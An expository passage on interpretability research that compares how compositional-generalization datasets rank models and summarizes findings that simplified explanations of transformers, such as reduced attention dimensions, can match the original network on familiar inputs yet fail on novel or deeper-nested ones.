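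Of the four datasets, COGS had the highest average agreement with the others, 0.36. On tests with longer sentences than those in training, its τ was 0.54 with GeoQuery but only 0.01 with SCAN, while the two natural datasets reached only 0.23 with each other. These figures are imprecise because they come from just six models, but they suggest that a generated corpus of English sentences can be a better guide to natural data than an artificial command language.

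The comparison ranks models, but researchers who test interpretability methods need to know which method is best. The limited evidence on this is not encouraging. In Jumelet and Zuidema's attribution experiments, the baseline inputs that worked best on brackets were not the best for judging English sentences. Soulos and colleagues' learned slots closely imitated a network trained on SCAN but did poorly on the vectors of models for natural sentences.

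### Explanations that fail on new input

An explanation of a network can also be accurate on one kind of input and wrong on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by simplifying part of a network and checking whether it still gave the same answers. Researchers often interpret networks by simplifying them, for example by reducing high-dimensional vectors to the few dimensions along which they vary most.

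Their networks were small transformers trained on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The networks predicted closing brackets perfectly for nesting patterns seen in training and almost perfectly for new patterns. Accuracy fell to about 75% when the nesting was deeper than in training.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer, which finds the unmatched opening bracket, by reducing its query and key vectors from 32 dimensions to four. The layer compares each position's query with the keys of earlier positions to determine where to attend. On familiar patterns, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Testing only on familiar patterns would have suggested that the four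 dimensions captured everything important.

The simplified vectors seem to keep broad information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and lose finer distinctions. The broad information is usually enough on familiar strings. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Simplifying can also make a network look better than it is. In another test, Friedman and colleagues gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. The simplified network matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so an explanation based on it would overstate how well the original handles deep nesting.

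They found similar problems in networks trained on human-written code. They trained networks on Java, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name, and smaller for spaces and common keywords. For names, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on one of the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

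The networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. But sparse autoencoders may carry a similar risk, because researchers also fit them to vectors from a particular sample of text. A sparse autoencoder trained on short active and passive sentences might reconstruct their vectors almost perfectly and still omit information the model needs for a longer natural sentence.

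Friedman and colleagues compare this to a problem in neuroscience. Early researchers studied the retina with simple bars and grids. Later experiments with more natural images showed that some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which no experiment with simple bars could have revealed. Similarly, a component of a language model might become active only when word meaning and grammar suggest different agents. Researchers would never find it with a corpus in which every noun is an equally plausible agent.
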